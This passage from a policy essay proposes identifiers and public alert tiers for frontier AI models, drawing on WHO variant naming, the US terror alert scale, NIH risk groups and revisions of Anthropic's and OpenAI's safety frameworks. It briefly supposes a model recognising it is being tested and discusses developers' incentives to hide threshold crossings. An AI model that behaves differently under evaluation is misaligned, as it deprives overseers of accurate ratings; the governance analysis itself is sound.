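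WHO's rule of waiting until a variant changes the public health response is reasonable for deciding when to issue a new warning but poor for naming models, because testers need to know which version they have before they can find out whether it is different. A model should therefore get a new identifier whenever its parameters change, even if its rating stays the same. The product should get a new identifier when its tools or filters change.

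| Change | Identifier | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the parameters | New model version | Compare with the old version, and test fully if the new one is stronger |
| The developer offers a higher reasoning setting, which spends more computing power on each answer | Same model, new product version | Test again at the new setting |
| The developer connects new tools or loosens a filter | Same model, new product version | Rate that use again |
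| A customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service | Customer version of the same model | The developer tests in advance how far fine-tuning can push the model |
| Somebody else modifies open weights | New model, with its parent named | The parent's rating, until tests justify another |

The rating should assume the highest reasoning setting a customer can choose, because an attacker will choose it. A rating based on the default setting would describe only how ordinary customers use the model, though it would take less work to produce.

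There are too many customer versions to name publicly. The developer can keep a private record of them and add a public entry for any that turns out to be unusually dangerous.

Open-weight models are harder to name because nobody has to report a modification. A fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's files, can show that two downloads are identical even if their names differ. But changing a single parameter changes the whole code, so a fingerprint can't show that two models are related. Sites that host models could ask uploaders to name the parent, or both parents for a merged model, much as virologists mark a recombinant. Some uploaders will lie or leave the parent blank. Until testers establish the parentage of such a model, it would be safest to give it the rating of the most dangerous open model it could plausibly have come from.

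### An identifier, filled in

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a central database of frontier models and require developers to register before release. One parallel it draws is with US medical devices, which have unique identifiers linked to their product names, models and versions. The registry would also hold details such as training compute, training data, security and test results, but an alert needs much less information. The example below is for an invented agent product, Plover 3.

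| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | Plover 3 | For headlines and conversation |
| Model identifier | PLV-3-0417 | Changes whenever the parameters change |
| Product identifier | PLV-3-0417/agent-2 | Separates the agent from the chat version |
| Responsible organisation | Harbour Lane AI | Who has to act, and whom to call |
| Parent | PLV-2-1102, with further training | Which earlier ratings are relevant |
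| File fingerprint | 9c41e7b2 (shortened) | Reveals exact copies under other names |
| Access | Closed; business customers only | Who can use it |
| Tools | Web browser; can run code | What it can act on |
| Highest reasoning setting | Up to eight hours per task | The setting that testers must use |
| Safeguards | Cyber and biology filters, version 5 | What the rating in use depends on |

The tier belongs in a separate record that refers to the identifier, rather than in any of these fields, so that officials can change it without renaming anything. A bank wouldn't see most of these details. Its alert might read: "Plover 3 agent: cyberattacks, level 3 of 4, provisional until 14 March. Bring forward urgent repairs."

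McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable member in each measurable area. This saves paperwork, but the most capable member isn't always the most dangerous to the public, since a slightly weaker model in the same family could be worse if it has no filters. Each product should have its own entry, with the family recorded as a field. The proposal would also have developers check their entries twice a year, which is too slow for an alert system because a company can add a tool or remove a filter in an afternoon. Developers should update the entry before such a change goes live.

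They also want companies that use frontier models to verify that the models are registered, which would help a great deal. A hospital buying an AI product could then ask for the model's identifier and look up its rating, instead of guessing from the brand name which model the product uses.

### What tier labels suggest

Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" grades protections, but people can read the label in opposite ways. Some may think level 3 is safer than level 2 because a higher safety level sounds safer, while others may think it is more dangerous because higher numbers on warning scales usually mean more danger. Adding the word "safeguards" to the label would remove most of the confusion.

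"High" is a poor label for a tier because companies attach it to different abilities and it doesn't show how many grades lie above it. "Level 3 of 4" shows how many there are, and it makes changes to the scale visible. If officials add a level at the top, the label becomes "3 of 5". If they insert one in the middle, they should publish a conversion table and avoid comparing old and new ratings by number alone.

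Labels can also blame the wrong party. "Chinese model" or "American model" gives a bank no information about what the model can do, and it lumps careful developers together with careless ones. Naming the developer is fairer because, unlike a country that happens to sequence a virus first, the company made the model and may be able to fix it. But this can still discourage testing and reporting if a company that reports a worrying result on cyber abilities looks worse than a rival that never tested for them. To avoid this, the public list could show "not assessed" beside the rival's name in that area.

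A high tier can also work as an advertisement. A hospital would read a top rating for cyberattacks as a warning, but a security firm choosing a tool, or a criminal, may read it as proof that the product works. Regulators could stop developers from quoting their tiers in advertisements, though news coverage would still spread them. Publishing defensive steps alongside the rating would probably help more, because it would also give the people who need protection something they can use.

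The weather and avalanche studies didn't test AI alerts, and people may react differently to an unfamiliar danger than to storms they have seen forecast for years. A government could test its labels before launch with an experiment like Krocak's. It would show each participant one label, such as "ASL-3", "High" or "cyberattack alert, level 3 of 4", then ask how worried they are and whether they think the label describes the model or its safeguards. Participants should include hospital managers and bank security staff as well as the general public, because those staff will have to act on the alerts.

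## Who assigns the tier, and the pressures on them

Whoever assigns the tiers will sometimes have to give a rating that somebody powerful doesn't want. A high rating can cost a developer months of sales, and a low one can ruin an official's career if a disaster follows. The WHO and national governments have faced similar pressure over public alerts. Three of those cases are well documented, although some of the accusations remain unproven.

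### Travel bans after Omicron

South Africa reported Omicron to WHO on 24 November 2021. The next evening, Britain announced it was suspending flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. On 26 November, WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern, and the United States announced restrictions on travellers from eight countries in southern Africa. WHO advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing, and South African scientists warned that the loss of flights was delaying the chemicals they needed to sequence more samples.

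Those events are well established, and so is the virus's earlier spread beyond the region. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. People still dispute whether the bans gained other countries useful time. Many also claimed that the bans would make governments slower to report the next variant. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the reports a government decided not to make.

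Britain imposed the first travel ban before WHO had put Omicron in its top category, so that rating can't have caused it. WHO's categories didn't call for travel bans either. South Africa was harmed by its own report of the variant. An AI developer could likewise lose customers as soon as it publishes a worrying test result, even if the scheme attaches no penalty to any tier.

### The 2009 flu pandemic

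On 11 June 2009 WHO declared that the new H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, had reached phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Most cases turned out to be mild, and several governments were left with large stocks of unwanted vaccine. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat, and some alleged that drug companies were behind the declaration.

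Part of the critics' case is true. About a month before the declaration, WHO removed a statement from its website that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. In 2010 an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken payments from makers of flu drugs, and that WHO hadn't published these interests. Until the pandemic was over, WHO also kept secret the names of the committee members advising it on the declaration.

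An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's handling of the pandemic and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence for the allegation that companies influenced the decision. It did criticize WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, for its confusing definitions and for having no good measure of severity. WHO had reasonably wanted to protect the advisers from lobbying, but the secrecy made it much harder to answer the accusations.

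WHO also faced pressure in the other direction. In May 2009 several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, urged it to consider severity before declaring phase 6. They had good scientific grounds, but also an interest in avoiding the costs of a declaration. The vaccine contracts made these pressures worse, because a decision about how far the virus had spread now also determined whether governments had to start paying.

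### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, from green (lowest) to red (highest). On 1 August 2004, three days after the Democratic convention ended, the Department of Homeland Security raised the level to orange for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington. Officials soon acknowledged that much of the intelligence was several years old. Some Democrats alleged that the timing was meant to help President Bush win re-election, which Tom Ridge, the department's secretary, denied.

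In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, Ridge described a later dispute. A new video of Osama bin Laden appeared just before the November 2004 election. According to Ridge, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, argued for raising the alert level, but he saw nothing in the intelligence to justify it and wondered whether the argument was about security or politics. The alert level did not change.

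Frances Townsend, then the president's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had come into the discussion. Ridge later said he hadn't meant to accuse anyone of pressuring him. Senior officials did discuss raising the alert days before an election and didn't raise it, but Ridge's suspicion about their motives is unproven.

Even so, people had grounds to wonder whether the warnings were political. The sociologist Robb Willer found that Bush's approval rating rose by almost three points on average after a government terror warning. This doesn't show that anyone issued a warning to raise his approval, but the public couldn't see the intelligence and so couldn't have told an honest warning from a cynical one.

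In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert was to include a summary of the threat, advice on what people could do and an expiry date. The old scale never went below yellow, its middle colour, so for years the department told people to worry without saying what about. The expiry dates also helped officials, who no longer had to risk their reputations by announcing that the danger was over.

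### Why a developer might not declare a threshold

A developer has an incentive not to declare a tier that would require expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to pause.

This doesn't show that Anthropic ever hid a crossing, but the incentive can matter even if nothing is hidden. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff who would rather not declare that a model has crossed a threshold can keep asking for one more test, and each request will sound reasonable.

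Fines may not be enough to change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Trahan, who wrote the bill, gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day. Suppose that declaring a threshold would delay a product by 90 days at a cost of $5 million a day, or $450 million in total. Suppose also that a developer that hid the result would have a 30% chance of being caught and fined for a single violation.

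Cost of declaring: 90 × $5 million = $450 million

Expected cost of hiding: 0.3 × 90 × $1 million = $27 million

With these invented figures, hiding is far cheaper than declaring, and would still be cheaper if the developer were certain to be caught. The fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million a day (5 ÷ 0.3) to make declaring cheaper. The regulator could also make declaring less expensive. If the only immediate duties were more tests and a report, costing $10 million, an expected fine of $27 million would be enough to make hiding the more expensive choice. These calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and the consciences of its staff, any of which could matter more than the fine.

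### Clauses about competitors

A developer may also fear slowing down while its rivals carry on. Several companies therefore have clauses that let them relax their safeguards if others don't follow. Williams and colleagues describe the conditions on disclosure and overall risk in OpenAI's clause, and GovAI traces how Anthropic's clause widened.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | When it could use weaker safeguards |
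|---|---|
| First (2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe |
| Second | If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| Third (2026) | It starts with weaker safeguards, and adds stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead |

Under the second version, Anthropic also said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The third version starts from the opposite position. If rivals never adopt strong safeguards, both versions can lead to the same outcome, but Anthropic would have had to decide to abandon its starting position under the second, while it can keep it under the third.

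Under clauses like these, if two companies each promise to strengthen their safeguards once the other does, both can keep their promises forever without doing anything. The older kind of clause can fail even if both companies start with strong safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check a company's security, so one company might mistakenly believe the other has relaxed its safeguards and then relax its own.

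A government could end the wait by requiring the same safeguards of both companies. GovAI argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed its own bill. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

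In a public alert, a competitor's behaviour, like marginal risk, should affect only the response and never the tier.

### What a rating loses when nothing follows from it

Anthropic responded to the incentive problem by no longer promising to pause. GovAI saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would let others overtake it. It could keep the promise and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

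The change also had a drawback. While the promise was in force, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a government response. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. GovAI expects much less reaction if the company reports that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

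Events since then support both sides a little. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated research threshold, which no longer carried a commitment that could stop its work, as you would expect if companies speak more freely when the consequences are mild. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, so a company can still act without a promise tied to a tier. But this is one company over a few weeks, and its chief executive, who decided on the pause, can reverse it.

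A public scheme could keep some of the force by making only the less burdensome duties automatic. If a model entered tier 3 for cyberattacks, the developer would have to share its test results and the government would have to warn the banks, with no room for negotiation. Delaying or withdrawing the model would take a second decision, which officials would have to make within, say, ten days. If they chose not to restrict the model, they would have to publish their reasons. The developer would then have less to fear from the rating, and officials couldn't ignore it.

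### Four possible deciders

| Who decides | Access | Expertise | Speed | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including unreleased models | Knows its own models best, but knows less about attackers | Can rate a model before anyone else has seen it | Sales, investors and rivals |
| Government agency | Whatever the law or an agreement gives it, plus intelligence about attackers | Depends on whom it can hire | Days or weeks if it already has access | Ministers, elections and lobbying |
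| Independent auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Can be high, but there are few experienced firms | Usually weeks | The wish to be hired again |
| International panel | Little, unless companies or governments share | Can draw on many countries | Probably the slowest | Member governments and funders |

Developers have the best evidence for assigning a tier, but they also have the strongest incentive to set it too low. Anthropic has some internal checks. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously. But GovAI points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that it is required to bring in an independent reviewer only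 in narrow circumstances.

Employees who disagree with a rating may also have a lot to lose. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom said it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That reason is an allegation, but even if it is untrue, it could make other employees more careful about what they say.

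A government agency can combine a company's results with secret intelligence about who might misuse the model, without repeating all the company's work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as relying on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. In an alert system, the developer could propose a tier with its evidence, and the agency could confirm or change it. The agency would still need enough skilled people to notice missing tests.

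If independent auditors assign the tier, it matters a great deal who pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Testing a model is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same incentive to please its customer.

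There are also few qualified people. *Trust but Verify* had among its writers and advisers one person who now works at Anthropic, one now at OpenAI and one now at California's emergency services office. Such moves are normal in a new field, and banning them would leave agencies with few people to hire. It is more realistic to publish the moves and keep people off decisions about their recent or likely future employers.

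An international panel would be slow and might see very little, because neither companies nor governments like sharing details of dangerous abilities. Its main advantage is that it has no domestic industry to favor. A Chinese bank has little reason to trust an American agency's rating of an American model, and the reverse is also true. The panel would probably be more useful maintaining the scale and reviewing old ratings than trying to rate each model in its first week.

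### How the US government reviews models now

In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These reviews may not be fully voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring government approval before release would, in effect, put the administration's present approach into law.

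The White House's AI framework was still secret in October, when Democrats demanded answers about it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed list of tests would help developers train models to pass them and might also help attackers. Keeping the general rules secret is harder to defend, because without them a bank can't tell whether a model that passed review is safe for its purposes, or whether the review covered cyberattacks.

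At the end of September, six companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), the federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told the companies to report incidents.

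On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies will hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

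Many campaigners want more than this. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

### Three bills and a hazard scale

The three main bills in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

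| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No approval needed, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval needed first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

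The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would also let the regulator limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities, and require a set level of human oversight of development. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that "no industry gets to police itself". Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time (2<sup>18/3.6</sup> = 2<sup>5</sup>).

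The July summary of Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure, though Trahan has since revised the Act. An independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can request a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

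This is close to a well-designed provisional rating because officials can act early and the restriction ends if they do nothing. The penalty for defying an order, up to $10 million a day, is also large enough to outweigh the cost of the delay in the example above.

The July version has two gaps as a template for alerts. First, the Secretary would send each order to Congress, but the summary mentions no duty to tell the public, so a hospital already using the model might be the last to learn of it. Second, only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, must have a verifier. A smaller company could train an equally dangerous model without a verifier to make the 72-hour referral.

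In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were separately negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

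Many models are worrying but not bad enough to block, so a power to block models can't substitute for alert tiers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to proposing a public scale. It would have the national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires.

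The framework would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. They would look only at national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The framework compares this to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories, and to federal oversight of big banks and nuclear plants.

Bank supervision shows that examiners placed inside a company can become too close to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. People who work inside a company for years tend to adopt its views. Moving examiners between companies every year or two would help, and would also let them compare how different developers run the same test.

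Fixing the safeguards for each level in advance would make the rules clear, but it would also bring back the incentive that Anthropic described, because the developer would know exactly how burdensome a higher level would be. The incentive would matter less than it does under a company's own policy, because government examiners with full access make it harder to hide that a model has crossed into a higher level. The developer would still have strong reason to dispute borderline results.

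### The case against government ratings

One good argument against government rating is that the government doesn't yet know how to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist and will probably take years to build. If Congress cancelled state laws before then, there could be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal framework.

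This is a strong argument about the order in which to do things, but a weaker one for leaving ratings to the companies, which also lack the methods. If an agency published provisional ratings and stated its confidence in them, the gaps would at least be visible. The agency would also need money. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a draft bill from June that offered the responsible agency $100 million a year but relied entirely on private audits and included no federal veto over releases.

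Other critics worry more about having too many regulators. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants one federal law to override state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. He was writing about a framework of six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell had outlined two days earlier (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). He has a point about ratings, because a national bank would learn very little from them if fifty states put the same model in different tiers.

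The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would instead let states go further than federal law, and none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. These positions are easier to reconcile for an alert than for regulation in general, because the country could have one scale and one official tier for each model while each state decided what its own hospitals and agencies must do at that tier.

The most serious objection is that a government may abuse the power. An official who can block a dangerous model can also threaten a company that has annoyed the president, or go easy on one that has been helpful. The dispute over the terror alert shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a political decision from an honest one. In the FRONTIER Act's July version, the Commerce Secretary appoints the official who oversees the verifiers and also issues the emergency orders, so a president would need to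 pressure only one person. If the government issues the only rating and gets it wrong, everyone who relies on it is wrong too, whereas rival ratings at least show that experts disagree.

This is a better argument for limiting the power to block models than for keeping the government out of rating them. An agency that can only publish a tier and its reasons has much less to threaten anyone with. But a false "tier 4" would still frighten off customers, so such an agency also needs rules that make pressure harder to apply and easier to see.

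### Protecting the people who decide

The first protection is to publish reasons with every rating. These should include the tests, the results that mattered most, the agency's confidence and what evidence would change the rating. Where details would help attackers, the agency could withhold them and say so. If a minister then demanded a lower tier, someone would have to write down a reason, and outside experts could judge it.

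The panel should also publish dissent. Suppose seven members put a model in tier 3 by four votes to three, and the minority thinks the model recognized that it was being tested. A bank would want to know that, because a rating this close may well change next month. WHO's experience in 2009 suggests publishing the members' names and financial interests from the start. The vote count and the minority's arguments should appear with the rating, but individual votes can stay private so that nobody can punish or reward members for them.

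The people who choose the tier shouldn't also decide on, or answer for, the most burdensome responses. If the same official has to rate a model and order its withdrawal, fear of a lawsuit will affect the rating. WHO separated rating from response after the swine flu dispute. Its 2013 guidance told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase. But a rating with no consequences is easy to ignore, so the tier should still trigger the least burdensome duties automatically.

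Deadlines stop people from postponing difficult decisions. The agency might have five working days to issue a provisional tier after it receives a developer's results. If it missed the deadline, the developer's proposed tier would appear, marked "not checked", unless the closest earlier model had a higher tier, in which case that tier would appear instead. Developers should also have a deadline for submitting results, because they would otherwise delay them until after the launch.

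Developers that report early also need protection, or they will be punished for it, as South Africa was when other countries imposed travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer for a dangerous ability reported within three days of discovery, while keeping full penalties for concealment. The regulator couldn't guarantee that the developer would keep its customers, though marking untested rival models "not assessed" would help.

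Appeals are necessary because some ratings will be wrong. The alert should normally stay in force during an appeal, since a developer could otherwise suspend any alert for a few weeks by objecting to it. A different panel should hear the appeal within about a month and consider the evidence, not how the rating has harmed the company.

Developers shouldn't be the only ones who can appeal. Suppose an agency gets 20 ratings wrong in a year, ten too high and ten too low. Developers appeal the ten high ratings and win eight. Nobody appeals the low ones, because no developer wants a higher tier. The agency is left with two ratings that are too high and ten that are too low, even though it started with no bias and all eight corrections were right. Outside researchers, other agencies and organisations at risk, such as hospitals and banks, should therefore be able to request a higher rating if they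 have new evidence. They would have the same right to be heard as the developer, and a panel could reject weak requests quickly.

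## Revising ratings and rules

A successful appeal changes one model's rating. Sometimes officials will also want to change the scale itself, because too many models fall into one tier or a tier's definition no longer makes sense. If a scheme handles both kinds of change in the same way, people soon can't compare this year's ratings with last year's.

Suppose an agency has twelve models in its top tier. In January it narrows the tier's definition and reviews new test results. Seven models drop out, five because of the new definition and two because the tests were reassuring. A newspaper could truthfully report that the number of top-tier models had fallen by more than half. But only two turned out to be safer than people had thought, and a bank looking at the list couldn't tell which two.

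Ratings should change faster than rules. A new rating depends on evidence about one model, so a small panel should be able to issue it within days. New rules affect every model, so developers, researchers and the organisations that rely on the ratings need time to comment. Officials should also avoid rewriting a definition during a dispute about a particular model, because the new wording could decide the dispute.

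NIH has a quick procedure for revising its risk groups. Changing its list of microbes counts as a "Minor Action", which staff can take after consulting the chair and at least one other member of an advisory committee (NIH, 2011). In 2013 NIH also used minor actions to tighten precautions for H5N1 bird flu viruses that can spread between mammals, and the changes took effect as soon as it published them.

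### WHO clears out its top category

By early 2023, WHO's top category had stopped being useful. WHO counted every descendant of Omicron as the same variant of concern, and Omicron had accounted for more than 98% of public sequences since February 2022. Goodman reports that WHO had stopped adding to its two upper categories and started a separate list of Omicron subvariants to monitor. Some of these differed greatly. For example, the scientist Trevor Bedford told TIME that BA.2 was about 30% more transmissible than the original Omicron.

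On 15 March 2023 WHO began rating Omicron's descendants separately and narrowed its definition of a variant of concern to major steps in the virus's evolution that call for major public health interventions (WHO, 2023). It reclassified the original Omicron as a "previously circulating" variant of concern, alongside Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta. It rated XBB.1.5 a variant of interest, the only one at the time according to Geddes.

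The change let WHO show that one descendant of Omicron deserved more attention than the others, while keeping the top category free for a more dangerous variant. When JN.1 spread widely later that year, WHO could call it a variant of interest without suggesting that it was as dangerous as Delta.

One drawback of the 2023 definition is that some real harms are no longer enough to make a variant a "variant of concern". Under the definition WHO (2021) used for Omicron, a variant could qualify just by spreading more easily or by making tests or treatments less effective, if the effect mattered globally. Under the 2023 definition, a future variant that made a new antibody drug useless, as Omicron's descendants did to earlier ones, would not qualify for that reason alone, and neither would one that only spread more easily.

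The change was also easy to misread. XBB.1.5 was part of Omicron, a variant of concern, on 14 March and became a variant of interest the next day, although the virus was the same. WHO had to add that the change did not mean Omicron was no longer a threat. The naming problem also did not improve. Geddes reports that about 1,700 lineages shared the name Omicron by October.

People also forget which rules applied when, and if specialists can do this, so can a busy hospital manager. *Perspective Overview of Changing Population Immunity to COVID-19*, a review from November 2025, uses the 2023 criteria to explain WHO's designations of variants of concern. But WHO had designated all five variants before those criteria existed, and it designated Omicron without evidence about severity.

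WHO was probably still right to narrow the definition, since a category that includes nearly every circulating virus is useless as a warning. WHO could have reduced the confusion by publishing the old and new ratings side by side for a few months. It does print the date of the latest change beside each definition, and the dates differ because it revised the lowest category again in October 2023. An AI alert could include the version of the rules in the rating itself, as in "level 3 of 4, 2026 rules".

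### Two viruses that moved down a group

West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, and laboratories there handled it at biosafety level 3. NIH did not add it to risk group 3 until October 2011, in the same notice that added the SARS virus, which had caused an outbreak in 2003 (NIH, 2011).

Moving West Nile virus to a lower risk group was also slow. The 2020 edition of the main US biosafety handbook reduced the recommended containment for the virus to level 2, according to a training presentation from Michigan State University. NIH proposed a matching change to its risk group in August 2023. It received 28 comments, most of which raised no general concerns, and published the final decision the following April (NIH, 2024). The change took effect on 30 September 2024 (University of Maine, *Biosafety NIH Revisions*, 2024), when the virus had been in group 3 for almost 13 years.

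The case for the move was that the virus had become established in the country and usually causes only minor symptoms. It can still kill and has no specific treatment, but a laboratory accident adds little to the public's risk when mosquitoes already carry it.

Part of the delay came from NIH combining the new West Nile rating with new rules for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The package took effect almost 14 months after it was proposed, although NIH could apparently have changed the rating alone as a minor action. Laboratories were handling the virus too cautiously, so the delay mostly cost money. But it would be unsafe to leave an AI model's rating too low until the next edition of the rules.

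Old ratings can also remain in other organizations' records. One entry in ABSA's database still lists West Nile virus as NIH group 3, beside the handbook's level 2. A regulator that changes a model's tier should therefore notify the cloud providers and hospitals that use the model, as well as updating its own website.

NIH provisionally placed SARS-CoV-2 in risk group 3, then moved it to group 2 in 2025, while the original SARS virus and MERS stayed in group 3. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* explains that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reviewed the virus's current characteristics and its effect on the population, and now recommended at least biosafety level 2. By 2025 most people had some immunity to the virus from vaccines or infection, so an escape from a laboratory would have done much less damage than in 2020.

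### OpenAI removes two levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped the lower two because they played no practical part in its safety work.

That is a good reason for a company's internal policy, since a boundary that changes nobody's behaviour has little use there. The lower levels were more useful to outsiders, who could see from a move from Low to Medium that a model was getting closer to High. Now a model can approach High without any change in its published level. Older ratings, such as the Medium that OpenAI gave GPT-4o in 2024, also can't be converted into levels on the new scale.

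The same revision removed persuasion from the main categories of OpenAI's framework and left it to the company's other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. These changes matter more than the number of levels because they determine which dangers and which versions of a model OpenAI examines. They were easy to overlook because OpenAI presented the revision largely as a simplification.

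### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went further. Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But the company said the thresholds hadn't persuaded governments to act, partly because it often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed them. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

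Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the top level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for its undefined upper levels, but to its credit it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

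The table follows the comparison by GovAI.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Levels for two steps beyond current abilities | Only the next step |
| AI research thresholds | One for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for dramatically faster progress | One, for two years of progress in a single year |
| Safety argument | Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risk acceptable at the lower research threshold | A "strong argument", recommended for the whole industry |
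| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment, with an escape clause | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological only, divided into known and new |
| Public reports | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

The merging of Anthropic's AI research thresholds shows how a new rule can hide a change in danger. In February, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold. The new policy removed that threshold, and the same models were below the one that remained. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold too. The policy has no higher threshold for AI research, so if Anthropic's next models speed up research even more, they won't cross a new one.

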